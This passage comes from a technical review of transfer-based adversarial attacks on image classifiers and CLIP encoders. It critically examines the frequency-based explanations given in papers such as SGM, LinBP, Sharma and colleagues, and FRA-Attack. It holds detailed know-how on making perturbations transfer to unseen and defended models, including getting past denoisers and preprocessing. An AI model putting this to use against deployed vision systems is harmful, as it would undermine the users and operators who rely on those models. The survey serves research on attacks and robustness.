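Some attacks change how the gradient propagates back through the surrogate without changing its predictions. Later papers often describe two of these methods as frequency methods. *Season*, for example, says that both "argue that low-frequency components are more transferable", although the original papers do not argue this.

The skip gradient method (SGM) comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*. In a ResNet, each block adds the output of a few layers, the residual module, to its own input. The path that carries the input past the module is the skip connection. If the module computes f(z), the block outputs z + f(z), and its derivative is 1 + f′(z). SGM multiplies the second term by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Writing a, b and c for the derivatives of three successive modules, the gradient through the three blocks becomes proportional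 to

$$(1+\gamma a)(1+\gamma b)(1+\gamma c) = 1 + \gamma(a+b+c) + \gamma^2(ab+ac+bc) + \gamma^3 abc$$

With γ = 0.5, the gradient path through all three residual modules has an eighth of its normal weight, while the path that skips them all keeps its full weight. The idea came from an experiment on ResNet-18 in which Wu and colleagues bypassed the last two residual modules during backpropagation. This raised the attack's success rate on a VGG19 victim model from 52.5% to 62.1%.

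They say this is because skip connections expose more "low-level information", which transfers better. "Low-level" here refers to features from a network's early layers, not to low frequencies. Early features such as edges and fine texture include a lot of fast variation. A later paper on the method, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), likewise says that gradients from skip connections carry more transferable information.

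*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) introduced the other method, linear backpropagation (LinBP). A ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so during backpropagation it normally blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. LinBP runs the network forward as usual but computes the gradient as if some of the later ReLUs weren't there, so the result is no longer the true gradient of the surrogate's loss. Guo and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues that perturbations transfer because networks behave almost linearly. They use the term "low-frequency" only when describing another group's attack.

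Both methods improved transfer considerably. The table gives the untargeted ASR without and then with each method. The LinBP results are for CIFAR-10, with a VGG-19 surrogate and a wide ResNet victim, and the SGM results are for ImageNet, with a DenseNet-201 surrogate and an Inception v3 victim.

| Attack | Success on surrogate | Success on victim |
|---|---|---|
| LinBP, single step | 66.7% → 92.5% | 39.5% → 55.6% |
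| LinBP, iterated | 99.96% → 100% | 64.3% → 91.6% |
| SGM, single step | 81.5% → 87.7% | 31.2% → 37.9% |
| SGM, iterated | 99.9% → 99.7% | 36.0% → 65.5% |

In the single-step results, success rose on the surrogate too. If the methods had only removed directions that help against the surrogate alone, success there should have fallen. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting a gradient that is misleading over a large step. The iterated results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because success on the surrogate was already close to 100%.

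These methods might still change the spectrum. A ReLU sets scattered entries of the gradient to zero, much as max-pooling does, and skipping that step could make the gradient smoother. But neither original paper tests whether a frequency effect explains why the methods work, so this explanation is a guess.

*Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) comes closer to testing whether pooling artefacts affect transfer, by comparing ordinary attacks with versions that deleted more of the gradient at random or restored what ReLU and max-pooling layers had blocked. It concludes that blocking gradients harms transfer. Its remedy for max-pooling uses the softmax function to share the gradient among all the values in a block, with larger values getting larger shares. For a block with values (2, 1; 1, 0), a plain softmax gives shares of about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07.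 The shares still add up to 1, so the constant component is unchanged, but the energy outside it falls from 75% of the total to 32%. In this example the remedy acts like a mild low-pass filter within the block. But it also gives a gradient to values that had none, so better transfer may not be due to the change in frequency.

### From artefact to surrogate-specific component

Even a pure artefact isn't necessarily specific to the surrogate. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 shrink their feature maps at the same stages, so their grids line up if both receive images of the same size. Whether a pattern from one helps against the other depends on the weights. Suppose the surrogate's gradient repeats the tile (1, 1; 1, −1), and the attacker adds a small multiple of this gradient to the image. If the victim's gradient has the same tile, each tile contributes 4 units to the rise in the victim's loss, 1 from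 the tile's mean and 3 from the variation around it, which is the artefact. If the victim's −1 is at the top left instead, the mean still contributes 1 unit but the artefact contributes −1, so the total is zero. The artefact therefore helps against one victim and cancels the useful part of the perturbation on the other, although both victims have the same strides and the same gradient energy at every frequency.

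Models are more likely to share patterns caused by uneven overlap, since these depend partly on how many weights multiply each pixel, not only on the weights' values. Differences in image size make sharing less likely. Wu and colleagues enlarged perturbed images from 224 to 299 pixels for Inception victims, which stretches a two-pixel pattern to about 2.7 pixels, so it lines up only intermittently with a two-pixel grid in the victim.

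A surrogate-specific component can also be low-frequency. If most photographs of one animal in a model's training set have a green background, the model may respond strongly to a faint green tint, which has close to the lowest possible spatial frequency. A model without that bias would not. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a penalty to the loss and showed that training alone can change which frequencies a model responds to.

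Transfer rates between architectures don't distinguish between these explanations. In *Season*, a momentum attack computed on ResNet-50 succeeded on 90.4% of images against ResNet-101 but on only 29.3% against ViT-B/16. Either downsampling artefacts or learned features shared by the two ResNets could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute it to convolutional networks relying on texture and transformers on shape, and cite their energy ratios in support. But those ratios describe each model separately, and neither *Season* nor *Saliency Strikes Back* compares two models' gradients band by band to see whether their signs agree.

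## Do low-frequency perturbations transfer better?

A direct test of the low-frequency claim is to confine perturbations to one part of the spectrum and try them on other models. Later papers cite two early studies on this question, but only one tested transfer.

### Searching by querying the victim

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, studied attacks that need no surrogate. The attacker queries the victim model and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation. The boundary attack, for example, starts with a noise image that the victim misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original photograph. At each step the attacker adds random noise and keeps the result only if the victim still misclassifies it. Guo and colleagues drew this noise only from the lowest-frequency DCT components. Against a ResNet-50, this reduced the median number of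 queries from 4,020 to 1,128. For a targeted attack that estimates the gradient from random samples, the median fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

These savings depend on how often a random guess is useful. Let g_S be the part of the victim's gradient that lies in a chosen set of m DCT components. For a perturbation of length ρ within this set, the linear estimate of the change in the loss is

$$\text{random direction: } \frac{\rho\,|g_S|}{\sqrt{m}} \qquad\qquad \text{best direction: } \rho\,|g_S|$$

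where the first value is a root mean square. Restricting the search makes m smaller, so a random guess does better if the chosen components hold more than their share of the gradient's energy. The best perturbation can only get worse, because g_S is never longer than the whole gradient.

Guo and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to images and found that a ResNet-50 was easiest to fool when the noise used only about the lowest 1/64 of the frequency components. A gradient-based attack confined to the same components still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared error of its perturbations was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. A linear model gives this ratio if those components hold 40% of the gradient's energy. A random perturbation confined to them would then have about five times the effect of an unrestricted one of the same size (√(0.4 × 64) ≈ 5.1).

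Restricting perturbations to low frequencies helps an attacker who has to guess but hurts one who has the victim's gradient. A transfer attacker also has a gradient, but from another model. Guo and colleagues never tested perturbations made on one model against another, so their results are evidence about search efficiency, not transfer. They credit the finding on transfer to Sharma and colleagues.

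### Masks of equal size

By 2019 several attacks had improved after suppressing high frequencies, including one that won a 2018 competition by smoothing the gradient. Sharma and colleagues asked whether this was due to the low frequencies themselves or only to the smaller search space. They compared four masks that keep n×n of the 299×299 DCT components, each at n = 256, 128, 64 and 32. If low frequencies helped only by shrinking the search space, any mask of the same size should have helped as much.

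For n = 128, their formulas give these masks, where the indices run from 0 to 298:

| Mask | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Low | both indices below 128 |
| Middle | larger index between about 191 and 230 |
| High | larger index above about 270 |
| Random | about 29 rows and columns, chosen at random |

They applied the mask at every step and again at the end, so the sign step couldn't put energy back into the deleted components, which it could do in the experiments by Maiya and colleagues. They ran the momentum attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with one or ten steps.

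The low mask beat the other three in every setting, both on the surrogate itself and in transfer, which rules out the size of the search space as the explanation. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, gave the same pattern. The paper counts this as further evidence against the search-space explanation, but both operations are also low-pass filters, so the result mainly shows that the DCT mask's sharp cut-off isn't essential.

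The control has two limitations. First, the middle mask lies well above the middle of the frequency range. At n = 128, no mask isolates the waves with indices between 128 and 191, so the comparison provides little evidence about frequencies just above the low band. Second, bands with equal numbers of components can hold very different amounts of gradient energy. The low mask may have performed best because models agree on low-frequency directions, or only because each model responds strongly to low frequencies.

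### Which pairs of models benefit

Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on four surrogates: one ordinary Inception v3, a group of three ordinary networks, one adversarially trained Inception v3, and a group of three adversarially trained networks. They tested the perturbations on six victims. The first was an undefended NASNet, then a leading image classifier, and the second was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The other four were this second network with preprocessing added, each using the steps from one of the four best defences in a NeurIPS 2017 competition. The winning defence used a trained denoiser, and the others used random resizing and padding, geometric changes such as rotation, and median smoothing.

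The table gives the untargeted ASR, in percent, that Sharma and colleagues obtained for ten steps on three of the victims. The first figure in each cell is without a mask, and the second is with the low mask at n = 128.

| Surrogate | NASNet (undefended) | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 30 → 27 | 9 → 18 | 7.3 → 18 |
| Three ordinary networks | 70 → 65 | 18 → 46 | 21 → 48 |
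| One adversarially trained network | 7.9 → 39 | 7.8 → 37 | 4.1 → 36 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 19 → 62 | 13 → 60 | 5.8 → 60 |

Between ordinary networks, the low-frequency mask made transfer slightly worse. Single-step attacks also transferred less well with the mask, with success falling from 21% to 17% and from 33% to 28%. A gap of three points on 1,000 images could be chance, but success was lower with the mask in all four comparisons.

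This counts against the claim that the high frequencies of an ordinary surrogate's gradient are useless against other models. If they were, deleting them should have left more of the pixel budget for useful changes and raised the ASR. Sharma and colleagues conclude that undefended models share vulnerabilities beyond the low frequencies. But the mask deleted 82% of the components and lowered the ASR by only a few points, so the low frequencies were nearly enough for transfer on their own.

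The low mask raised the ASR in the other 22 pairs of surrogate and victim, with both one step and ten. Preprocessing gave almost no protection against the low-mask attacks. With the three adversarially trained surrogates, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on the adversarially trained victim alone and 54–60% of the time with a preprocessor in front. Guo and colleagues similarly found that their query-based low-frequency search got past JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels, while the ordinary boundary attack made no progress.

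Sharma and colleagues say in their discussion that the low mask doesn't help when no defended model is involved. This is more accurate than the claim in their introduction that the benefit is significant only for defended models. The first column of the table shows that the mask raised success on the undefended NASNet from 19% to 62% when the surrogates were adversarially trained.

The targeted results were much weaker. Even with a budget of 32/255, the low mask did not make targeted attacks transfer to defended victims. It did help when the source was the adversarially trained network and the victim was that same network with a preprocessor in front. Low-frequency targeted perturbations could therefore survive the preprocessing, and the difficulty was transferring them to a different network.

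### The CIFAR-10 exception

On CIFAR-10, every reduction in the number of frequencies made the attack weaker or left it unchanged. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps:

| Components kept | ASR on the model itself | Transfer from an adversarially trained surrogate | Transfer from an ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
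| 16×16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 4×4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The last column is weak evidence because the victim misclassifies 12.9% of images without any perturbation. If those errors count as successes, the ordinary surrogate's perturbations added only about 1.5 points, which left almost nothing for a mask to improve. In the more informative middle column, keeping a quarter of the components lowered the success rate by about nine points. On ImageNet, by contrast, keeping 18% of them more than quadrupled the success rate between adversarially trained networks.

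They attribute the difference to image size, but the training examples and pixel budgets also differed. The CIFAR-10 model trained on PGD examples computed against itself, while the adversarially trained ImageNet victim trained on examples from several models.

### Does the victim's sensitivity explain the results?

The victim's sensitivity to low frequencies explains only some of the results. It fits the best-known part of the ImageNet results, since Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarially trained models are most sensitive to low frequencies there. But the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in their study were also most sensitive to low frequencies, and the low mask didn't help against such a model. Sensitivity also doesn't explain the results for NASNet. The low mask slightly lowered success against it with ordinary surrogates and more than tripled success with adversarially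 trained ones, though NASNet's sensitivity was the same in both cases.

A small calculation shows what is missing. Let s be the surrogate's gradient and g the victim's, and split each into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. If the attacker moves a fixed distance along s, the victim's loss rises in proportion to (A + B)/|s|, where

$$A = s_{\text{low}} \cdot g_{\text{low}}, \qquad B = s_{\text{high}} \cdot g_{\text{high}}$$

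If the attacker deletes the high frequencies first and moves the same distance, the rise is A/|s_low|. Let a be the share of the surrogate's gradient energy at low frequencies, so that |s_low| = √a · |s|. For positive A, the filter then helps when

$$\frac{B}{A} < \frac{1}{\sqrt{a}} - 1$$

With a = 0.4, the filter helps if the high frequencies contribute less than 58% as much as the low ones. With a = 0.9, the limit is 5%. The pixel budget and the sign step would change these figures, but the benefit would still depend on the surrogate's spectrum, the victim's sensitivity, and how well the two gradients agree.

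This gives a possible account of all four cases:

- An adversarially trained ImageNet victim responds weakly to high frequencies, so B is small and the filter helps.
- Two ordinary networks agree well enough at high frequencies that B is slightly above the limit.
- The high-frequency gradients of the adversarially trained ImageNet surrogates don't match NASNet's, so B is small although NASNet responds to high frequencies. For these surrogates, the high-frequency claim looks right.
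- An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 surrogate has most of its gradient energy at low frequencies, so a is close to 1 and the filter has little to remove.

The account was fitted to known results, and Sharma and colleagues report no gradient spectra that could confirm it. The third case is the most doubtful. It requires adversarially trained ImageNet surrogates whose gradients have substantial high-frequency content, but the adversarially trained ImageNet models that Krishnamachari and colleagues measured were most sensitive to low frequencies. The two groups of models may have been trained differently.

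All the networks in this experiment are convolutional and date from 2018 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to transformers or newer defences. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* found that low-frequency perturbations against CLIP needed about eight times the budget of high-frequency ones to do the same damage. If undefended CLIP encoders also respond similarly to high-frequency perturbations, a low-frequency mask could reduce transfer between them by more than the few points lost between ordinary convolutional networks.

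### Opposite citations

Later papers cite these experiments for opposite conclusions. *FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) states that low-frequency perturbations are known to transfer less effectively between models, citing Sharma and colleagues, and builds an attack around middle frequencies. Yuan and colleagues (2026) write that confining perturbations to low frequencies "already yields stronger black-box transfer", citing Guo and colleagues.

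Yang and colleagues' reading is correct for ordinary surrogates and ordinary victims, though the loss there was small. It doesn't hold in general, because it conflicts with the other 22 of the 24 pairs. Yuan and colleagues describe those 22 pairs correctly but cite a study that didn't test transfer. RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind the 2019 study, reports in a summary that low-frequency perturbations were more effective against defended models but did not improve transfer between undefended ones.

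The distinction matters for the 2026 attack, whose surrogates are CLIP encoders. If these and the victims' vision encoders had ordinary training, the closest match in the 2019 table is the pair of ordinary networks, where deleting high frequencies didn't help. Yuan and colleagues weaken high frequencies gradually instead of deleting them, so the earlier result doesn't show that their method fails. It does mean they need their own evidence, and they don't repeat the comparison of equal-size masks.

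### Targeted attacks

Two further studies seem to show that low frequencies are especially useful for targeted transfer. Neither tests this cleanly.

*Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions* (Wujunde, 2019) covers fooling images, which are synthetic pictures that look meaningless to people but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. They have no original photograph and no pixel budget. Wujunde reasoned that the fine noise in these images comes from the surrogate's strided and pooling layers, so smoother images should depend less on the surrogate's architecture. The surrogate was VGG19 and the default target class was "starfish". On four other classifiers, images from plain gradient ascent reached the target class in 1–2% of 100 samples, while images from four methods meant to suppress high frequencies reached it in 67–96%.

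The gap is very large, but these methods do more than remove high frequencies. One rotates, rescales and shifts the image before each step, so the image has to work at many angles, sizes and positions, which could improve transfer at any frequency. Another optimises the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. The best method generates the image with a small network that turns each pixel's position into a colour. A fifth method uses the same kind of network but adjusts it by evolutionary search instead of gradients. Its images transferred in only 0–1% of cases, so smoothness alone is not enough for transfer. The successful methods also had no pixel budget, so they may have produced images that any classifier would label a starfish.

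Wujunde then trained a network to change ordinary photographs so that their deep features resembled those of the smooth fooling images. Targeted success rates on the same four classifiers were 87–92%. But the training also penalised noise in the output, which discourages high frequencies, so it's unclear whether the matched features or the smoothness caused the transfer.

The name of the other method is misleading. Wang, Shi and Wang (2023), in *LFAA*, call it a "Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack", but "low-frequency" describes the part of the image to which they add the perturbation. They blur the image x with a Gaussian filter W, add the output of a generator G trained for the target class c, and clip the result to within 16/255 of the original. Before clipping, the total change is

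$$x_{\text{adv}} - x = G(x, c) - (x - W * x)$$

The term in brackets is the fine detail of the photograph, so the attack removes high frequencies from the image, and this removal is itself a high-frequency perturbation. The generator learns to add the texture of the target class. The idea came from a preliminary experiment in which Wang and colleagues replaced the fine detail of 1,000 images with that of a picture of a bull mastiff. Five classifiers misclassified 21–42% of the resulting images, although they rarely predicted "bull mastiff" (0.3–6.1%).

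The full LFAA method transferred far better than attacks that compute each perturbation from gradients. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, its targeted ASR on DenseNet-121 was 80.1%, compared with 0.4% for the momentum attack and 55.2% for C-GSP, an earlier method with the same generator architecture. LFAA also beat C-GSP on average over seven defences, by 36.8% to 29.4%, but not on every one. Against the denoiser that had won the 2017 competition, LFAA reached 68.6% and C-GSP 62.0%. Against an ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, LFAA reached 18.2% and C-GSP 23.5%.

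Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the blur but didn't confine the generator's output to different bands, so we can't tell from their results which frequencies caused the transfer. They did find that a perturbation with a substantial high-frequency part can succeed at targeted transfer, even through a denoiser. The generator had learned from 10,000 images instead of one, which may have helped it find textures that many classifiers associate with the target class.

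## Which frequencies carry the features that models share?

Perturbations may transfer because different models learn to rely on the same features. A feature here is anything a model can compute from an image, and it is useful if it helps predict the label. Some useful features are fragile, meaning that a small change to the pixels can reverse them. Suppose that photographs of cats contain faint stripes, alternately two brightness levels above and below their surroundings, and that photographs of dogs contain the same stripes with light and dark swapped. A classifier can use the stripes even if people never notice them. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to four levels can turn the cat's stripes into the dog's, which will mislead every model that relies on them.

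This explanation doesn't depend on frequency, since the stripes could be wide or narrow. To connect it with the frequency hypothesis, researchers need to find which frequencies contain the fragile features that models share.

### Models trained on filtered images

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, credit the shared-features explanation to Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Bernhard and colleagues trained classifiers on low-pass or high-pass images and measured how well adversarial examples transferred between each of these and a regular model trained on unfiltered images. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and "Small ImageNet", which has ten broad classes with 3,000 training images each, at 224×224 pixels.

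Their filter cuts the Fourier spectrum along a square of 2h×2h coefficients around the zero frequency. The low-pass filter keeps the inside of the square and the high-pass filter keeps the outside. For the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the filters keep these shares of the coefficients:

| h | Low-pass filter keeps | High-pass filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 6 | 14% | 86% |
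| 12 | 56% | 44% |

The filter stays in front of the trained model, so it also removes part of any perturbation added to the image. The attack was an iterated one designed for transfer, with a budget of about 8/255. The three datasets gave similar patterns:

| Surrogate | Victim | Transfer as the filter gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Low-pass | Falls |
| Low-pass | Regular | Falls |
| High-pass | Regular | Falls |
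| Regular | High-pass | Almost constant |

Bernhard and colleagues conclude that an effective perturbation has to use a wide part of the spectrum. The table's first row is weak evidence for this. Like Yin and colleagues, they found that the regular CIFAR-10 model's perturbations have a fairly flat spectrum. The strongest low-pass filter would therefore remove about 98% of the perturbation's energy before it reached the victim, so we would expect transfer to fall regardless of which features the models shared.

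In the second row, perturbations computed on low-pass models transferred less and less as the surrogate's training images lost more of their high frequencies. These perturbations are mainly low-frequency, and the regular CIFAR-10 and SVHN models were sensitive to low-frequency noise, so the perturbations should have transferred well if models generally shared low-frequency directions. A surrogate-specific component can therefore be low-frequency.

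This is consistent with the ImageNet results of Sharma and colleagues, who found that low frequencies were nearly enough for transfer between ordinary networks. Their surrogates had learned from unfiltered images, and the mask applied only to the perturbation. A model that never sees high frequencies has to extract more information from the low ones, so it may learn low-frequency features that an ordinary model doesn't use.

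Similarly, the high-pass surrogates became less useful as they lost low frequencies. On Small ImageNet, transfer to the regular model was already poor at h = 5. This filter removes only 100 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel, although those 100 hold much of the energy of a natural image.

The exception is the last row, where the regular model's perturbations lowered the accuracy of high-pass models to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet, however strong the filter. This counts against the claim that the high frequencies of a regular surrogate's gradient are mostly noise, because these models received only high frequencies. But a high-pass filter also leaves very little of the photograph, so the perturbation is large compared with what remains. A test with random noise of the same size would show how much this contributes to the drop in accuracy.

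Bernhard and colleagues also infer that the features shared by regular and low-pass models are mainly robust, since perturbations transfer poorly between the two kinds of model. Low-pass models can still be vulnerable to attack, as the low-pass CIFAR-10 classifier that Huang and colleagues attacked kept almost no accuracy. Such a model has fragile low-frequency features, but a regular model may not share them.

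The frequencies that carry the fragile features seem to depend on the dataset. In another experiment, Bernhard and colleagues trained models on normal images with a penalty if low-pass filtering changed the class scores. Under a PGD attack, the best of these models kept 41% accuracy on SVHN but 0% on CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet. When they added a similar penalty for high-pass images, the best results were 12% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on Small ImageNet. Their explanation is that the information that identifies a house number in SVHN is mostly low-frequency, while the other two datasets have useful information across the spectrum.

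### Frequencies of the loss function

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack*, argue that models agree on low frequencies because training fits these first. These are frequencies of the loss as a function of the whole image, not spatial frequencies within the image. A loss has high frequencies in this sense if it rises and falls many times as the image changes gradually.

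Leaving out the label, they write the surrogate's loss as a sum of waves:

$$L(x) = \sum_j a_j\, e^{i w_j \cdot x}$$

Each w_j is a vector with one entry per colour value, so we can display it as an image. Its length gives the frequency of the wave in Fan and colleagues' sense. The gradient of the wave is a multiple of w_j, so the gradient's spatial frequency depends on how the entries of w_j are arranged, not on the length of w_j. For example, with four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) have the same length and therefore the same frequency in this sense, but the first gives a uniform tint and the second alternates as fast as possible. Multiplying either vector by ten makes its frequency in this sense ten times higher but doesn't change its spatial frequency.

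Suppose that the victim's coefficients are a_j + Δ_j. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss is then approximately

$$L(x+\delta) + \sum_j \Delta_j e^{i w_j \cdot x} + \sum_j \Delta_j e^{i w_j \cdot x}\, (i\, w_j \cdot \delta)$$

The first term is the loss on the surrogate. The second is a difference between the models that the attacker can't influence, and the third depends on the perturbation. Fan and colleagues want to keep the third term small, and they give two reasons to avoid high frequencies. High frequencies have longer w_j, which magnify any disagreement between the models, and earlier studies suggest that the coefficients Δ_j are small mainly at low frequencies.

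They don't measure these coefficients, because a Fourier expansion over all possible images is intractable. Their evidence comes from testing how well attacks from DenseNet and EfficientNet surrogates transfer to five victims at successive stages of the surrogates' training. Transfer first rose and then fell, which they attribute to the surrogates learning low frequencies first and high frequencies later. The rise can easily be explained without frequencies, since a network that has learned almost nothing can't provide a useful gradient. The fall fits their account, but it would also occur if longer training made the surrogates learn quirks of their training images at any frequency.

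The attack they propose averages over copies of the image with random Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, averaging multiplies each wave in the loss by

$$e^{-\sigma^2 |w_j|^2/2}$$

Averaging sin(x) + sin(10x) over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 keeps 96% of the first wave's amplitude and 1% of the second's. The same averaging suppresses high frequencies of the loss as a function of the input, but it is not a low-pass filter on the pixels of the gradient. It reduces a tint and a pixel-by-pixel alternation equally if their frequency vectors w_j have the same length.

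The transfer results also differ from those of the low-frequency mask that Sharma and colleagues used, which helped against adversarially trained victims but not between ordinary networks. The noise-averaging attack helped most against ordinary or weakly trained victims. With the CLIP image encoder as the surrogate, it reached 68.6% against an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 59.5% for the best of seven other attacks. Against adversarially trained ImageNet models, its lead was 10.9 points when the training budget was 0.5/255, but it shrank to 1.1 points at 2/255 and disappeared at 8/255. (These rates count every misclassified image, and strongly trained models make more mistakes on clean images, so the attacks had less room to differ there.)

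### A perturbation limit based on Gabor waves

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, attribute transfer to "spectral sensitivities" that architectures share. They replace the usual limit on each pixel with one based on a Gabor frame, a collection of overlapping waves that each fade out away from a central position. The perturbation must satisfy

$$\delta^{T} M \delta \le \varepsilon^2$$

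where the matrix M measures how strongly δ overlaps with these waves. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, which is long in directions that M penalises lightly and short in the others.

Kouni and colleagues' attack transferred in 74.5% of cases, averaged over pairs of ordinary ImageNet models. AutoAttack, a standard test of a model's own robustness, reached 33.6%, and a Fourier version of PGD reached 32.8%. For pairs of defended models, the rates were 63.4%, 30.9% and 32.1%, respectively. Kouni and colleagues infer the models' shared sensitivities from these rates. A direct test would measure how strongly each model responds to each frequency of the input, as spectrum saliency maps do, and compare the results across models.

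A more basic problem with the comparison is that the attacks may not have made changes of similar size. Kouni and colleagues matched the volumes of the sets of allowed perturbations, but sets of equal volume can allow perturbations of very different lengths. For an image with n colour values, the usual pixel limit ε allows a perturbation of length at most ε√n. A ball with the same volume has a radius of about 0.48ε√n. If we make half of the ball's axes ten times longer and the other half ten times shorter, the volume stays the same, but the attacker can use a perturbation of length 4.8ε√n.

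The settings in the paper suggest that the ellipsoid is very uneven. Its Gabor waves are as wide as the image and have only two frequencies along each axis, zero and the one that changes sign at every pixel. A wave that repeats every four pixels is nearly orthogonal to waves of either frequency, so M barely limits it. Large changes at middle frequencies may therefore explain much of the attack's success. Kouni and colleagues report better visual similarity scores for their attack than for the others, but only for example images, not as an average over the test set.

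### Frequencies in the list of patches

Yuan and colleagues look for shared features inside the vision encoder. Their method, FRA-Attack, perturbs a source image to make its encoder features resemble those of a target image. One part of the loss compares a single summary vector for each image. Another compares the features of the patches, which the encoder handles as a list, usually ordered row by row from the top left.

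If e_0, …, e_{P−1} are the feature vectors of the P patches, the DCT along this list gives

$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{P-1} e_n \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{P}\left(n+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right]$$

Each component F_k is a feature vector. FRA-Attack drops components 0 to 9 and keeps the longest of the remaining vectors. Yuan and colleagues say these contain the models' "intrinsic visual focus", meaning the parts of a picture that different models attend to.

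For k = 0 the cosine is always 1, so F_0 is the sum of all the patch features, or P times their mean. For any other k, the cosine's values add up to zero. With four patches and k = 1, for example, they are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. Adding the same vector c to every patch changes F_k by c times this sum, which is zero, so content common to all patches affects only F_0.

This explains why the method can pick out an object against a plain background. Suppose that every patch has the feature vector b, except that patch m has b + f. Then for every k ≥ 1,

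$$F_k = f \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{P}\left(m+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right]$$

The background has vanished, leaving only the difference f. Yuan and colleagues drop the slow components because they expect them to repeat what the summary vector already contains. The calculation also holds for components 1 to 9, though, so it is a reason to drop the mean but not to start at component 10.

The example also contradicts their claim that the selected components are mutually orthogonal, which would mean that each one adds separate information. The cosine waves are orthogonal, but the feature vectors F_k need not be, and in this example they all point in the direction of f or its opposite.

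Once it has selected the components, the method compares the two images by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of items to another. The cost of matching two components is one minus the cosine similarity of their feature vectors. Suppose that there are two components for each image, with these costs:

| | Target component A | Target component B |
|---|---|---|
| Source component A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
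| Source component B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Matching A to A and B to B costs 0.85 on average, while swapping them costs 0.25, so the plan swaps them. (The actual method uses a smoothed version, which spreads each match over several components.) The attack then changes the image to lower the total cost. The loss uses frequency to select features, but the cost doesn't depend on k, so a component at one frequency in the source can match a component at a different frequency in the target.

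### What "high frequency" means here

Component k makes k half-waves along the list of patches. For an encoder with 196 patches in 14 rows of 14, component 10 completes five cycles, so one cycle takes about 39 patches, or 2.8 rows. Its value changes by at most 0.16 from one patch to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1. A pattern that completes one cycle from left to right in every row makes 14 cycles along the list, which puts it at component 28, well inside the "high" band. This band therefore includes coarse layout, such as whether an object is on the left or the right.

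The method treats vertical layout very differently, because moving down one row means moving 14 places along the list. Suppose every patch in one half of the picture has the same feature vector and every patch in the other half has its opposite. If the halves are top and bottom, 96% of the energy is in components 0 to 9, which the method drops. If the halves are left and right, the method keeps about 99% of the energy. Turning a picture on its side can thus move its main contrast from the "low" band to the "high" band, although the contrast is equally coarse either way.

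Yuan and colleagues use the same cut-off for three CLIP encoders that divide the image into different numbers of patches:

| Patches | Length of one cycle at component 10 | Component with one horizontal cycle per row | Share of components dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 (7×7) | 9.8 patches, or 1.4 rows | 14 | 20% |
| 196 (14×14) | 39.2 patches, or 2.8 rows | 28 | 5% |
| 256 (16×16) | 51.2 patches, or 3.2 rows | 32 | 4% |

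In the encoder with 49 patches, even horizontal stripes that change at every row lie mainly at component 7, below the cut-off, whereas in the other two surrogates they lie above it. "High frequency" therefore refers to different layouts in the three surrogates. The exact cut-off may not matter much, since the average attack success rate stayed between 60.0% and 60.7% for cut-offs from 5 to 20.

To support the idea of a visual focus, the paper shows heat maps for six pairs of images. In these maps, the target image's high-frequency energy is concentrated on the main subject, such as a kite or a fire hydrant. The maps come from a single encoder and use a cut-off of 20, whereas the attack uses 10. They show that this encoder's features change around prominent objects, as we would expect from the calculation with one distinctive patch, but they don't show that other models attend to the same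 places.

### High-frequency features and low-frequency gradients

FRA-Attack can select high frequencies in the list of patches and still weaken high frequencies in the input gradient, because a pattern that changes quickly along the list can change slowly across pixels. On a 224-pixel image, a wave that completes one cycle from left to right has a frequency of d = 0.006 on the pixel scale that Yuan and colleagues use, where 1 is the maximum. In the list of 196 patches, the same wave is at component 28, which counts as high-frequency. Even a smooth chequerboard that alternates from each patch to the next reaches only d = 0.06, so the two scales barely overlap.

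But the two choices aren't independent either. Yuan and colleagues say that the two parts of their method combine without interference because they act on different arrays. The gradient that they filter is the gradient of the alignment loss, along with that of the summary-vector loss. By the chain rule, the contribution of the patch features to it is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{P-1} J_n^{T}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_n}$$

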